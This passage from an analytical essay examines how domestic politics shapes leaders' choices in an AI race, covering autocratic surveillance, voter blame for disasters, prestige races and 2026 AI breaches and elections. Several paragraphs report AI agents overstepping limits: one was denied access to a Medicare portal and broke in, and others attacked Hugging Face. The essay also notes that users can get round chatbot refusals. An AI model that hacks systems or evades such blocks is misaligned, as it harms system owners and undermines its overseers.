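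But the existing 100 supporters have a good reason to prevent this. Each would be better off as one of the last 10 and much worse off if dropped. Under the example's welfare formula, a supporter would agree to the change only if their chance of being kept were at least three in four, but the average chance is one in ten. Generals and party bosses who understood what automation meant for them would therefore resist it. A ruler might overcome their resistance by replacing people one department at a time, or by moving faster than they could organise. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right about the speed of progress, moving that fast would be easier than it has been for past rulers.

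### How control could fail

In their 2022 essay *Spirals of Delusion*, the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI may also leave a ruler knowing less about his country. Censorship and fear distort the information that reaches a dictator, and an AI system that learns from this information can reinforce his mistakes. Democracies also make mistakes, but a free press and elections give them more ways to discover their errors.

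Suppose two districts have equal numbers of angry residents, but for historical reasons police have made 90 arrests in the first and 10 in the second. Software trained on these arrests would send most patrols to the first district, where police would then make most of the next year's arrests and so appear to confirm the prediction. The arrests would reflect where police had patrolled rather than how many residents were angry, so a revolt in the second district would surprise the ruler.

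Protests are also a source of information. Beraja and colleagues mention an argument that news of local unrest helps Beijing discover what local officials are hiding. If facial recognition deters people from protesting, Beijing loses some of this information. Surveillance provides other information in return, without relying on reports from officials who have careers to protect. But cameras record what people do, and people who know the police are watching may act loyally whatever they think.

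Language models are difficult to censor. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", but a useful model has to be trained on a vast range of text, including criticism of the government. Companies can train a model to refuse certain questions, but users can look for wordings that get round the refusals. Companies also lose control of a model once anyone can download it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to discuss subjects the original avoided. Such versions matter less inside China, where the authorities can block foreign services and punish companies. Stricter training also has a drawback, because officials who ask an obedient model for advice may receive the same flattery they already get from subordinates.

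The people who run the surveillance system may be the greatest danger to the ruler. In 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence agency shot and killed President Park Chung-hee, who had depended on the agency to control his opponents. An AI system that reads everyone's messages would give its operators evidence against every member of the inner circle, and perhaps against the ruler.

In the selectorate model, how much a ruler must spend to stay in office depends on how easy the system's operators are to replace. If his 10 supporters are engineers and security chiefs whom any successor would need, and each has a 90% chance of keeping a place under that successor, he has to spend about 30% of revenue, compared with 1.2% if they are easy to replace. If they were certain of their places, he would have to spend all of it. Automation might therefore reduce the number of supporters a ruler needs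 but still make them more expensive. A ruler could divide control of the system among rival agencies, as many dictators do with their security forces, but he would then have to employ more people and accept that the agencies might hide information from one another.

### Domestic control and the international race

An autocrat who uses AI for domestic control has a reason to keep spending on it even when a rival slows down. In the illustrative race, the insulated leader's effort was 0.25, of which 0.2 came from the contracts he gave to supporters. If each unit of spending also brought him 0.1 of extra support by making his office safer, his effort would rise to 0.35, and only 0.05 of that would depend on winning the race.

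A treaty that limited the largest training runs would not affect most police systems, because facial recognition needs far less computing power than training the most advanced models. A ruler who hoped to replace officials and soldiers with more general AI would have a stronger reason to refuse such a limit, or to break it secretly.

Surveillance could make an autocrat either more or less willing to risk an accident. In the illustrative model, if winning the race secures his office and disaster ends his rule, raising his chance of staying in office from 50% to 90% lowers the risk he chooses from 0.5 to 0.06. But surveillance might also protect him from public anger after a disaster. If a disaster cut his chance of staying in office only from 90% to 80%, he would choose a risk of 0.5 again.

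## Blame for accidents and unseen safety work

The large-coalition leader in the illustrative race was careful because a disaster would lose her three times as much support as a victory would gain her. This assumes voters would blame her for the disaster, which they might not. They may also fail to reward her for preventing one, because they don't see the disasters that safety work prevents. The best evidence on how voters treat prevention comes from floods, storms and earthquakes in the United States, so applying it to AI is an inference.

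### Relief wins votes and preparation does not

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, asked whether American voters reward presidents for federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness. Relief pays for losses after a disaster, such as farmers' ruined crops, while preparedness limits losses beforehand through measures such as flood control and firefighter training. They combined records of spending, disaster damage and presidential votes in about 3,100 counties for the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself in other years and allowed for national swings, so a county that always floods or always votes Republican would not distort the results.

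Where relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points. On this estimate, about $27,000 of relief won one extra vote. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes.

Yet preparedness saved far more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that raising preparedness spending by 1% over two election cycles cut damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million. Preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so the extra 1% cost $6.7 million. Each extra dollar therefore saved about $7.37 in the next cycle. Including savings in later years, they put the total at about $15 per dollar, assuming 4% interest and defences that lose 6% of their value a year. The next project might save less per dollar than the average, because governments probably do the most urgent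 work first.

The government still spent little on preparedness, an average of $195 million a year between 1985 and 2004, compared with $3.05 billion on relief. It spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief before the 1988 election, and only 5 cents before the 2004 election.

### Are voters being irrational?

Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid for collective work such as clearing debris. This fits poorly with selectorate theory, which predicts that leaders who need millions of supporters will rely on public goods. Payments to individual farmers are private goods, and presidents sent more relief to places that had supported them. A county received about 1.8% more relief for each additional percentage point of its vote that the president's party had won at the previous election.

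Healy and Malhotra tested several other explanations. Voters did not reward even projects that started and finished within one term, which suggests the problem was not confusion about which president deserved the credit. Spending in the last year before an election had about the same effect on votes as earlier spending, which suggests the problem was not short memories either. Larger projects won no more votes than small ones. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, however, so voters may not have heard about the work.

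These results are also compatible with a more generous view of voters. A voter can see a relief cheque but not the flood that a levee prevented, so it is sensible for her to judge a president by the cheque, even if this leads to bad policy. She might also credit someone else for the levee, though Healy and Malhotra found no sign that governors benefited, and their estimates for senators were too imprecise to show whether they did.

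The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* argues that legislators underestimate public interest in preparedness and could improve their chances of re-election by funding it. But voters can be interested in preparedness without voting for the president who paid for it, and Healy and Malhotra measured votes. However, their data end in 2004, and attitudes may have changed since then.

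Living with danger does not seem to be enough to make people favor preparedness spending. Survey respondents in fire-prone parts of northern California and on hurricane coasts did not support it any more than people who faced little risk.

A catastrophe can make prevention popular for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. The measure won majorities even in Los Angeles and Orange counties, which most of the money would not protect. In New Orleans, 30% of residents said in late 2006 that repairing the levees and pumps should be one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions differed slightly, but the drop is too large for the wording to explain all of it. If AI follows the same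 pattern, safety rules will win votes for a short time after an accident.

### Spending on what voters can see

Governments may neglect prevention even when voters understand its value. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror*, shows this with a model of voters, a government and a terrorist group. In the model, some security measures, such as airport screening, are visible to voters but protect against only one kind of attack, and terrorists can respond by switching to another target. Others, such as intelligence work, help against every kind of attack, but voters cannot observe them.

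Suppose that $1 million spent on airport guards prevents ten attacks on airports, but terrorists attack eight railway stations instead. The guards then prevent only two attacks overall, while the same money spent on undercover agents would prevent five. But voters can count only the guards. If they suspect that the government would rather spend the money on something else, they have reason to demand guards, because a government that promised to hire agents could quietly break its promise.

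The overspending on visible measures arises when voters and the government want different things. If they had the same aims, voters could leave the choice to the government. The result is therefore most relevant to leaders with a political bias. Healy and Malhotra suggest that airline security may have received too much attention after the attacks of 11 September 2001 for a similar reason.

Voters mostly see signs of AI capability, such as a new model, a data centre or a headline about overtaking China. They don't see a test that found a dangerous flaw before release, or a training run that a company stopped in time. A leader who wants credit therefore has more reason to fund data centres than testing. Some safety measures are visible too, such as a summit or a law against one notorious misuse, and leaders may prefer these to more useful but unseen work. This is reasoning by analogy, not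 a finding about AI budgets.

The analogy with terrorism is loose, because most accidents do not involve an enemy looking for gaps. But AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, sometimes find ways around obstacles. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was denied information on an Australian government website and broke in to get it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A safeguard that blocks one route may therefore achieve less than it seems to, like the airport guards.

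Governments can try to make prevention more visible. In the late 1990s the US disaster agency ran a programme called Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters together with local businesses. Healy and Malhotra found that the Democrats, who held the presidency, improved their vote share between 1996 and 2000 by 1.9% more in counties with these grants than elsewhere. Other differences between the counties could explain the gap.

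### Adding blame to the race model

In the illustrative race, the large-coalition leader gains 0.2 from victory (G) and loses 0.6 from disaster (L), so her risk, G/(2L), is 0.17. If voters blame her for only half of all AI accidents, because they blame a company for the rest or never learn the cause, her average loss from a disaster falls to 0.3. Her risk then rises to 0.2/0.6, or 0.33, above the country's preferred 0.25.

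| Share of accidents voters blame on her | L | Her risk (s) | Chance of disaster if two such leaders race |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.6 | 0.17 | 3% |
| Two thirds | 0.4 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Half | 0.3 | 0.33 | 11% |
| One third | 0.2 | 0.5 | 25% |
| One sixth | 0.1 | 1 | 100% |

The leader starts out more cautious than the country wants, so she moves closer to its preference when voters blame her for slightly fewer accidents. Her caution matches the country's when they blame her for two thirds of accidents, and below that share she takes too much risk. Her effort stays at 0.12 throughout, so someone looking only at the budget would see no change as the race became more dangerous.

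Relief could reduce L further. If generous help after an accident won back another 0.1 of support for the leader with an L of 0.3, her L would fall to 0.2 and her risk would rise to 0.5. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how often voters would blame a leader for an AI accident. Leaders can also influence the share, most simply by leaving the dangerous decisions to companies.

### Hiding accidents in autocracies

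A dictator who controls the press can escape blame for an accident by keeping it secret. The insulated leader in the illustrative race had an L of 0.1 and chose a risk of 0.5. If he could hide half of all accidents, his L would fall to 0.05 and he would choose the maximum risk of 1.

His subordinates have their own reasons to hide accidents, including from him. In 2004 the Chinese government began giving each province "death ceilings" for several categories of accidental death. Exceeding a ceiling would hurt officials' chances of promotion. If a ceiling is 100, honest totals of 101 should be about as common as totals of 99, because no official can control accidents that precisely. But *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) found a sharp break in the reported totals at the ceiling in every category, which suggests that officials manipulated the figures.

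Some of the break may be real, since officials who were close to a ceiling near the end of the year could have closed dangerous workplaces until January. Provinces that also gave city officials incentives to improve safety had larger falls in accidental deaths, and Fisman and Wang conclude that incentives at different levels of government may reinforce each other. The program may therefore have saved lives, but part of the reported fall in deaths could be due to falsified reports.

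Penalties for each reported AI accident could have the same effect on Chinese companies and officials. Beijing would then underestimate the danger of its own programme, and Xi might accept risks he would refuse if he had accurate figures. He would himself be deceived, unlike a leader who hides accidents from the public.

Hiding an accident can also do a leader more harm in the end than disclosing it. A reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet authorities did not announce it publicly until 28 April, after monitors at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. A court later sent the plant's director to a labour camp, although the reactor's design had serious flaws that its operators did not know about. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader at the time, wrote 20 years later that the accident was perhaps the real cause of the Soviet collapse.

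In the model, whether a leader benefits from hiding accidents depends on how often he is found out and how much angrier people are when that happens. Suppose he loses twice as much support when he is caught hiding an accident as when he admits it. If he can hide three accidents in four, concealment still halves his L. If he can hide only half of them, his L is the same as if he had been honest. An AI accident inside a closed laboratory might be easier to hide than a radioactive cloud, but an agent that breaks into foreign computers leaves evidence in other countries.

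### Whom did people blame in 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American technology company. OpenAI then reviewed its records and in August discovered a breach from 18 June, when one of its agents opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The company reported this to the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public two weeks later. OpenAI said the agent had accessed combined health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

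Albanese blamed OpenAI, calling the breach "obviously unacceptable" and saying the company had taken "way too long" to tell the government, Information Age reports. He and his deputy, Richard Marles, also played down the damage. Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), and Marles called the impact "relatively minor". Politicians trying to avoid blame would say these things, but the statements also match what OpenAI has reported.

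The government had some responsibility too. Its portal was old, and after the breach the minister in charge asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected site. In *What does the OpenAI Medicare hack reveal about Australia's cyber security?*, Jha (2026) asked who is responsible for keeping government systems secure. Analysts told The Straits Times, in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, that the government had been slow to keep up with AI. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said Australia had no federal oversight of AI models.

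Albanese also used the breach to claim credit. On 24 September he told the United Nations that it showed the need for AI standards. His government also cited it as a reason for joining more than 20 other countries in a call for control of the most advanced models. An accident that voters blame on a foreign company can help a leader who promises to regulate that company.

Legislators mostly blamed OpenAI as well. Jo Briskey, who chairs a parliamentary committee on AI, called the breach "utterly unacceptable" at a hearing on 6 October, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. She belongs to Albanese's Labor Party, so she had little reason to accuse the government. Senator Sarah Hanson-Young of the Greens, who chairs a separate inquiry, was freer to do so, but she too directed her questions at OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to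 Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026).

Altman sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to the October hearing in his place. Kwon apologised and said the company should have told the government much sooner. He also advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it, which was embarrassing for both the government and his company.

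It is harder to say whom the public blamed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* cites a survey in which 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. JWS Research ran the survey in August, before Albanese announced the breach, so the results can't show whether Australians blamed him, OpenAI or both.

Australia is also a weak test of the race model, because Albanese did not decide how much risk OpenAI took. A better test is whether Americans blamed President Trump, whose government could have imposed stricter rules on the company. American officials and legislators investigated companies. Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI. Hawley is a Republican, like Trump, so he also had a political reason to focus on the company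 rather than on Trump.

On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face, so it cannot simply be a response to that attack. Trump left the companies to police themselves under a voluntary White House accord, and neither investigation was aimed at him.

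These cases are consistent with a low L for leaders when a private company causes the accident, but they involved little visible harm. Voters might react differently if an AI system shut down hospitals, and they would have more reason to blame a president who had just removed a safety rule.

Blaming companies for accidents may make the race safer even when leaders escape blame. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and that it told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. The company had taken between 10 and 40 days to report the Medicare breach after learning of it in August. But OpenAI made these changes voluntarily and could reverse them once attention fades.

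Australia is considering a law that would require companies to report AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome one. China's death ceilings suggest that punishing companies for the number of incidents they report would give them a reason to report fewer. Penalties for late or missing reports would give them a reason to be honest, provided someone outside the company can check.

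### What silence from China can show

No Chinese AI developer appears to have disclosed a comparable breach. Chinese companies may have had fewer accidents, perhaps because their best models were some months behind the American ones or because they gave their agents less internet access during testing. Or they may have had accidents that they hid or never looked for.

Searching for breaches is expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 specialised chips, and had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and told the Australian committee that it had found no similar breaches there. A company that had not searched could also truthfully say that it knew of no breaches.

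Silence about accidents is stronger evidence that none happened when accidents are more likely to become public. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a Chinese agent has broken into a foreign system. If 90% of such breaches would become public, hearing nothing should reduce that estimate to about 9%. If only 10% would, it should fall only to about 47%.

The silence is therefore fairly good evidence against a large accident that did obvious damage abroad, because the victims would have noticed and had little reason to protect a Chinese company. It is weak evidence against small breaches like the Medicare breach in Australia, which happened in June but did not appear in the public record until late September 2026. Reports from foreign victims and independent security firms would be better evidence than Chinese announcements, because neither group needs Beijing's permission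 to publish.

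## Credit for leading and blame for falling behind

The two stakes in the illustrative race are L, the support a leader loses after a disaster, and G, how much more likely the leader is to keep office after winning the race than after losing it. G combines credit for a visible national success with punishment for letting a rival get ahead.

Credit for leading and blame for falling behind each make a leader race harder. If the large-coalition leader's G doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, whether through more credit or more blame, her risk rises from 0.17 to 0.33 and her effort from 0.12 to 0.22. If she races a leader like herself, the chance of disaster rises from 3% to 11%.

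The balance between credit and blame does affect whether a leader would agree to stop racing. Suppose one leader would gain 0.3 of support from winning and lose 0.1 from losing, while another would gain 0.1 and lose 0.3. Both have a G, the gap in support between winning and losing, of 0.4. If each leader's country pauses together with its rival, her support stays the same. If each races an opponent like herself, with even odds, the first expects to gain 0.1 from the result and the second to lose 0.1. The risk of disaster and the cost of spending take almost 0.09 from each. The first leader is still slightly better off racing than pausing, while the second is worse off by about 0.19. A leader who wants credit may therefore refuse a treaty that a leader who fears blame would sign, as long as the second trusts the rival to keep it. These numbers are invented, like the others in the model.

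### Kennedy chooses the Moon

The Apollo programme is the best-documented case of a leader looking for a race to win. On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, and a week later an American-backed invasion of Cuba collapsed. On 20 April President John F. Kennedy sent a memo to his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, asking whether any space programme promised "dramatic results in which we could win".

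The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun told Johnson that the United States had an excellent chance of landing people on the Moon first. A landing needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviets had, so their lead in existing rockets would help them little. Kennedy announced the goal on 25 May. Leaders in an AI race cannot choose a weaker rival, but like Kennedy they may be able to choose a goal that suits them, such as building the largest data centre or getting the top score on a particular test.

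In a private, recorded meeting on 21 November 1962, James Webb, the head of NASA, resisted making the Moon landing the agency's overriding priority. Kennedy replied that he wanted to beat the Soviets and that the country should not otherwise be spending so much, "because I'm not that interested in space".

There is little evidence that voters rewarded Kennedy for the Moon programme. In a May 1961 Gallup poll, 58% of Americans said they would not like to see $40 billion spent on sending a man to the Moon. Kennedy's approval rating peaked at 83% just after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion, before he announced the programme, and was lower in the weeks after the announcement. The historian Roger Launius collected polls from the 1960s and found that most Americans thought Apollo was not worth its cost, except in a poll taken around the landing in July 1969. Nobody appears to have isolated the programme's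 effect on votes.

Apollo may have helped Kennedy politically in other ways. It brought contracts to many states, and NASA put its new centre for human spaceflight in Houston, the home of the congressman who controlled NASA's budget in the House. It also protected Kennedy from the charge that he was doing nothing about Soviet successes. In September 1963 he proposed to the United Nations that the United States and the Soviet Union go to the Moon together. His willingness to share the credit suggests that he cared about more than winning it, although he was also worried about the cost.

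### Why governments pay for prestige

In *The Price of Prestige* (2018), Lilach Gilady compares states with people who buy luxury watches. An expensive object shows that its owner can afford it, so a high price can be part of the attraction. She applies the idea to aircraft carriers and large scientific projects. This would help explain why a government might build the world's largest computing cluster when several smaller ones would be more useful.

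Paul Musgrave and Daniel Nexon compare the Apollo program with the large fleets that Ming China sent across the Indian Ocean in the early fifteenth century. They argue that dominant powers pay for such displays when they are unsure that others accept their leadership. Joslyn Barnhart argues that humiliated states often try to recover their standing at the expense of someone other than the country that humiliated them, as France did when it took Tunisia in 1881, ten years after losing a war to Prussia.

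All three explain the behaviour of states, and prestige abroad may benefit a whole country. If it helps the country win allies or customers, it belongs in V, the country's own value of winning, and a leader who pursues it serves the national interest. It adds to G only if people at home reward the leader for it. The polls on Apollo suggest that these rewards can be small even when the achievement is enormous.

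### The missile gap

Blame for falling behind can hurt a leader even when the country is ahead. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence predicted that the Soviets might have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. Kennedy, then a senator, accused the Eisenhower administration of allowing a "missile gap" and repeated the charge in his 1960 presidential campaign. Photographs from U-2 spy planes had shown no sign of a large Soviet force, but Eisenhower kept the flights secret, so he could not use the pictures to defend himself.

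The missile gap did not exist. In September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had between 10 and 25 launchers for long-range missiles, and even that estimate was too high. Kennedy had beaten Eisenhower's vice president, Richard Nixon, by about 0.2 percentage points of the popular vote. Almost any issue could have decided an election that close, so we can't know whether the missile gap did.

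The accusation continued to affect policy after Kennedy knew it was false. Some of his advisers thought that about 450 new Minuteman missiles would be enough. According to David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, defended his own figure of 950 as the smallest number he could take to Congress without being savaged. The United States eventually built 1,000.

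A president could face the same difficulty with AI. The strongest American models may be secret, because companies have not released them or because the military uses them, while anyone can test a new Chinese model. The president's opponents could then claim that China had taken the lead, and the evidence against that claim would be classified.

### A model of leaders who fear looking weak

The most detailed study of this incentive, *Domestic Political Survival and International Conflict* (Baliga, Lucca and Sjöström, 2011), is about military conflict. It models two leaders who each choose to be peaceful or aggressive, which could mean attacking or building a new weapon. Each leader knows what he would lose by being aggressive, but not what the other would lose.

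Suppose aggression against a peaceful rival brings a gain of 4, and staying peaceful against an aggressive rival brings a loss of 6. Anyone whose cost of aggression is below 4 is a hawk, who wants to be aggressive whatever the rival does. Anyone whose cost is above 6 is a dove, who always wants peace. People in between, including the median citizen, want to match the rival. After both leaders have acted, citizens support their own leader only if he did what they would have done.

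In a full democracy, the leader needs the median citizen's support, so he loses office if he attacks a peaceful rival or stays peaceful when the rival is aggressive. A dictator keeps office in either case. In a limited democracy, a minority can keep a leader in power. Baliga and colleagues assume that hawks outnumber doves, so there are enough hawks to save a leader who attacks without cause but too few doves to save one who stays peaceful under threat.

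If keeping office is worth 2, each leader will be aggressive as long as his cost is below the figure in this table.

| Chance that the rival is aggressive | Dictator | Limited democracy | Full democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 75% | 5.5 | 7 | 6.5 |

The leader of the limited democracy is the most aggressive whether the rival seems friendly or dangerous. The leader of the full democracy is the most peaceful when the rival seems friendly, but is more aggressive than the dictator when the rival seems dangerous. A leader who expects aggression becomes more aggressive, which gives the other side more reason to do the same.

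Baliga and colleagues assume that hawks outnumber doves, that the median citizen prefers peace when the rival is equally likely to attack or not, and that the higher a cost is, the fewer people have it. These assumptions can't all be true, because the first and third together imply that the median citizen prefers aggression at even odds. The finding about limited democracies still holds, because it doesn't depend on the median citizen leaning towards peace, but the model's explanation of peace between full democracies does depend on it.

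To test the model, the three economists used records of military disputes between 1816 and 2000, including threats and shows of force as well as wars. They divided Polity IV, an index of democratic institutions that runs from −10 to 10, into three equal parts and counted countries in the middle part as limited democracies. Britain, for example, counted as a limited democracy until 1879 because so few people could vote. Their main test covers 40,786 observations, each for one pair of countries in one year, and a new dispute began in about 5% of them. The test compares each pair with itself over time to account for old hatreds and geography.

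Pairs of limited democracies were the most likely to have a dispute, and pairs of full democracies were the least likely. Two dictatorships were about 35% less likely to have a dispute than two limited democracies in one version of the analysis and 59% less likely in another. The first version is crude, since about 30% of its predicted probabilities are below zero. Limited democracies came out as the most warlike under all 24 alternative definitions the economists tried, though the differences were not always statistically significant.

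The result is much weaker for 1946 to 2000 as a whole, when there were few limited democracies and only one of the five comparisons with other kinds of pair was significant. It reappears after 1984, when pairs of limited democracies were again significantly more likely to have a dispute than any other kind of pair, though that test uses only 2,946 observations. The data are consistent with leaders fearing for their jobs, but they record only which regimes had disputes and include no direct evidence of leaders' motives.

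Few of the governments that matter most in AI are limited democracies, so the finding about full democracies is more relevant. When a country changed from dictatorship to full democracy, its chance of a dispute with another full democracy fell by about 90%, but with a dictatorship by only about 12%. If speeding up an AI programme is like building a new weapon, an American president would be cautious while voters felt safe and would hurry once they saw China as a threat. This analogy depends on whether voters care about a rival's AI as much as they care about its missiles.

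### How governments talk about the race

Official statements give voters reasons to care who leads in AI. The American plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title, and China's national AI plan of 2017 set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Three days after the American plan appeared, China sought credit for leading on rules as well as technology by publishing its own plan for global AI governance and proposing an international organisation for cooperation on AI.

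Other governments seek credit for narrower achievements. The United Arab Emirates appointed the world's first minister for AI in 2017 and aims to be among the leading AI countries by 2031. India promoted the summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026 as the first global AI summit in the developing world. A leader can earn this kind of credit without building the most capable model. If voters are satisfied with being first in the region, or best at using AI in farming, their leader has less reason to accept the risks of racing to build one.

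Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that people mainly use talk of an AI race to argue against safety rules. He calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". Vice President JD Vance, for example, warned at a Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030.

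Abiri replies that leads in AI do not last. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so he sees little sense in giving up safety rules for a temporary advantage. He also thinks that good rules can help companies, and that racing would spread dangerous capabilities, including some useful for biological weapons. He thinks the Regulation Sacrifice persists because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want simple stories.

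Abiri's argument that short leads are worthless is stronger for countries than for their leaders. A three-month lead may do little for national security, but a president can still take credit for it, especially if an election falls within those months. A rival's brief lead can also embarrass a president even if it does the country no harm. Leaders may therefore overvalue short leads.

The Senate, however, showed little fear of seeming to hold America back. In May 2025 the House passed a bill with a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters said the country would otherwise lose to China. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Senators had other reasons to object, such as protecting their states' power to make laws, but almost none expected that being accused of helping China would end their careers.

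Being ahead may make restraint easier to defend. Axios reported that during Trump's visit to China in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety, and that this was possible only because the United States was in the lead. He may have been sincere, but an official would also say this to protect the president from the charge of weakness. If Bessent is right, the best time for an American president to agree to limits is while the lead is still obvious. But China then has more reason to refuse, because a freeze would leave it behind.

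### DeepSeek and the Sputnik comparison

The closest thing AI has had to Sputnik was the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in January 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's best public model and cost much less to use. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and on 27 January the American chip designer Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

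Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry, but he also said that a cheaper way of building AI could be a good thing. Two days later, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut off American cooperation with China on AI. The episode is weak evidence of whether voters punish leaders for falling behind, since Trump had been president for only a week and could blame his predecessor for any lag.

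In February, Xi Jinping invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a televised meeting with the heads of China's best-known private companies. The state had not built DeepSeek's R1 model, so Xi was sharing the credit for a success he had done little to create. Leaders can do this more easily with AI than with a space programme, because they can celebrate a company when it succeeds and blame it when it causes an accident.

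### Do voters punish caution?

Polls suggest that most Americans would accept slower progress in return for safety. When Gallup asked people in the spring of 2025 to choose between two priorities for the government, 80% chose maintaining rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI capabilities developed more slowly, and 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology, so the think tank had no obvious interest in this result.

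But neither option mentioned China. People can want safety rules and still be angry with a president who lets a rival take the lead. When Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in June 2018, respondents on average mildly agreed both that the United States should invest more in military AI and that it should work with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race. Some respondents read short arguments for national superiority or about the risks of a race, which changed their opinions only modestly. These results may be out of date, since both countries have changed a great deal since then.

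Experiments on military crises suggest that the public also judges leaders by what they have already promised. Michael Tomz (2007) asked Americans to judge a president who stayed out of a foreign conflict and one who threatened to send troops and then backed down. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher for the president who backed down. If AI works the same way, a president who announces a race will face more disapproval for slowing down later than one who never announced it. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks found that a president known as a hawk faces less disapproval for a conciliatory policy than one known as a dove, which could partly protect a president who has talked tough about China.

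Chinese opinion is harder to judge. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The survey was online, and its Chinese sample was more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. People can also like AI products without wanting a race, and no public survey seems to have asked Chinese people whether they would think less of Xi if China fell behind.

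If somebody did ask, people might not answer honestly. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) used a method that hides individual answers and found that direct questions overstated support for the Chinese government by about 25 percentage points. Chinese leaders can also influence how people react to restraint. In survey experiments on territorial disputes, Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe found that Chinese respondents were more forgiving of inaction when the government talked about the costs of conflict or about biding its time until China was stronger. Xi could use the same language to justify a slower AI programme, and this would be easier for him than for an American president because he doesn't face an opposition party.

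### The elections of November 2026

The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first in which AI was a prominent issue. Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, and data centres featured in television advertisements worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that industry-backed committees struggled to turn their money into victories.

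Voters showed their views on data centres most clearly where they could vote on the issue directly. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 41 local contests, and the side that wanted fewer data centres won 40 of them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement. The measures included five complete bans and twelve partial ones. But the contests were not a cross-section of the country. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that 21 of them were in Ohio.

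Estimates of how much AI affected votes for Congress depend on how pollsters asked. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found AI at the bottom of the list of things that drove people's votes. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Cato Institute, 2026) cites two other polls with similar results, but Cato is a libertarian think tank that opposes a national ban on data centres. The exit poll described in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) gives a very different impression.

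| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | AI and data centres as the most important issue | Under 1% |
| Cygnal, after the election | AI as what drove the vote | 1%, the lowest of all the options |
| Gallup, 2026 | Rank of AI and data centres among 11 issues | 10th |
| NBC News exit poll | Data centres as a factor in the vote for Congress | "Crucial" for 23%, "major" for another 33% |

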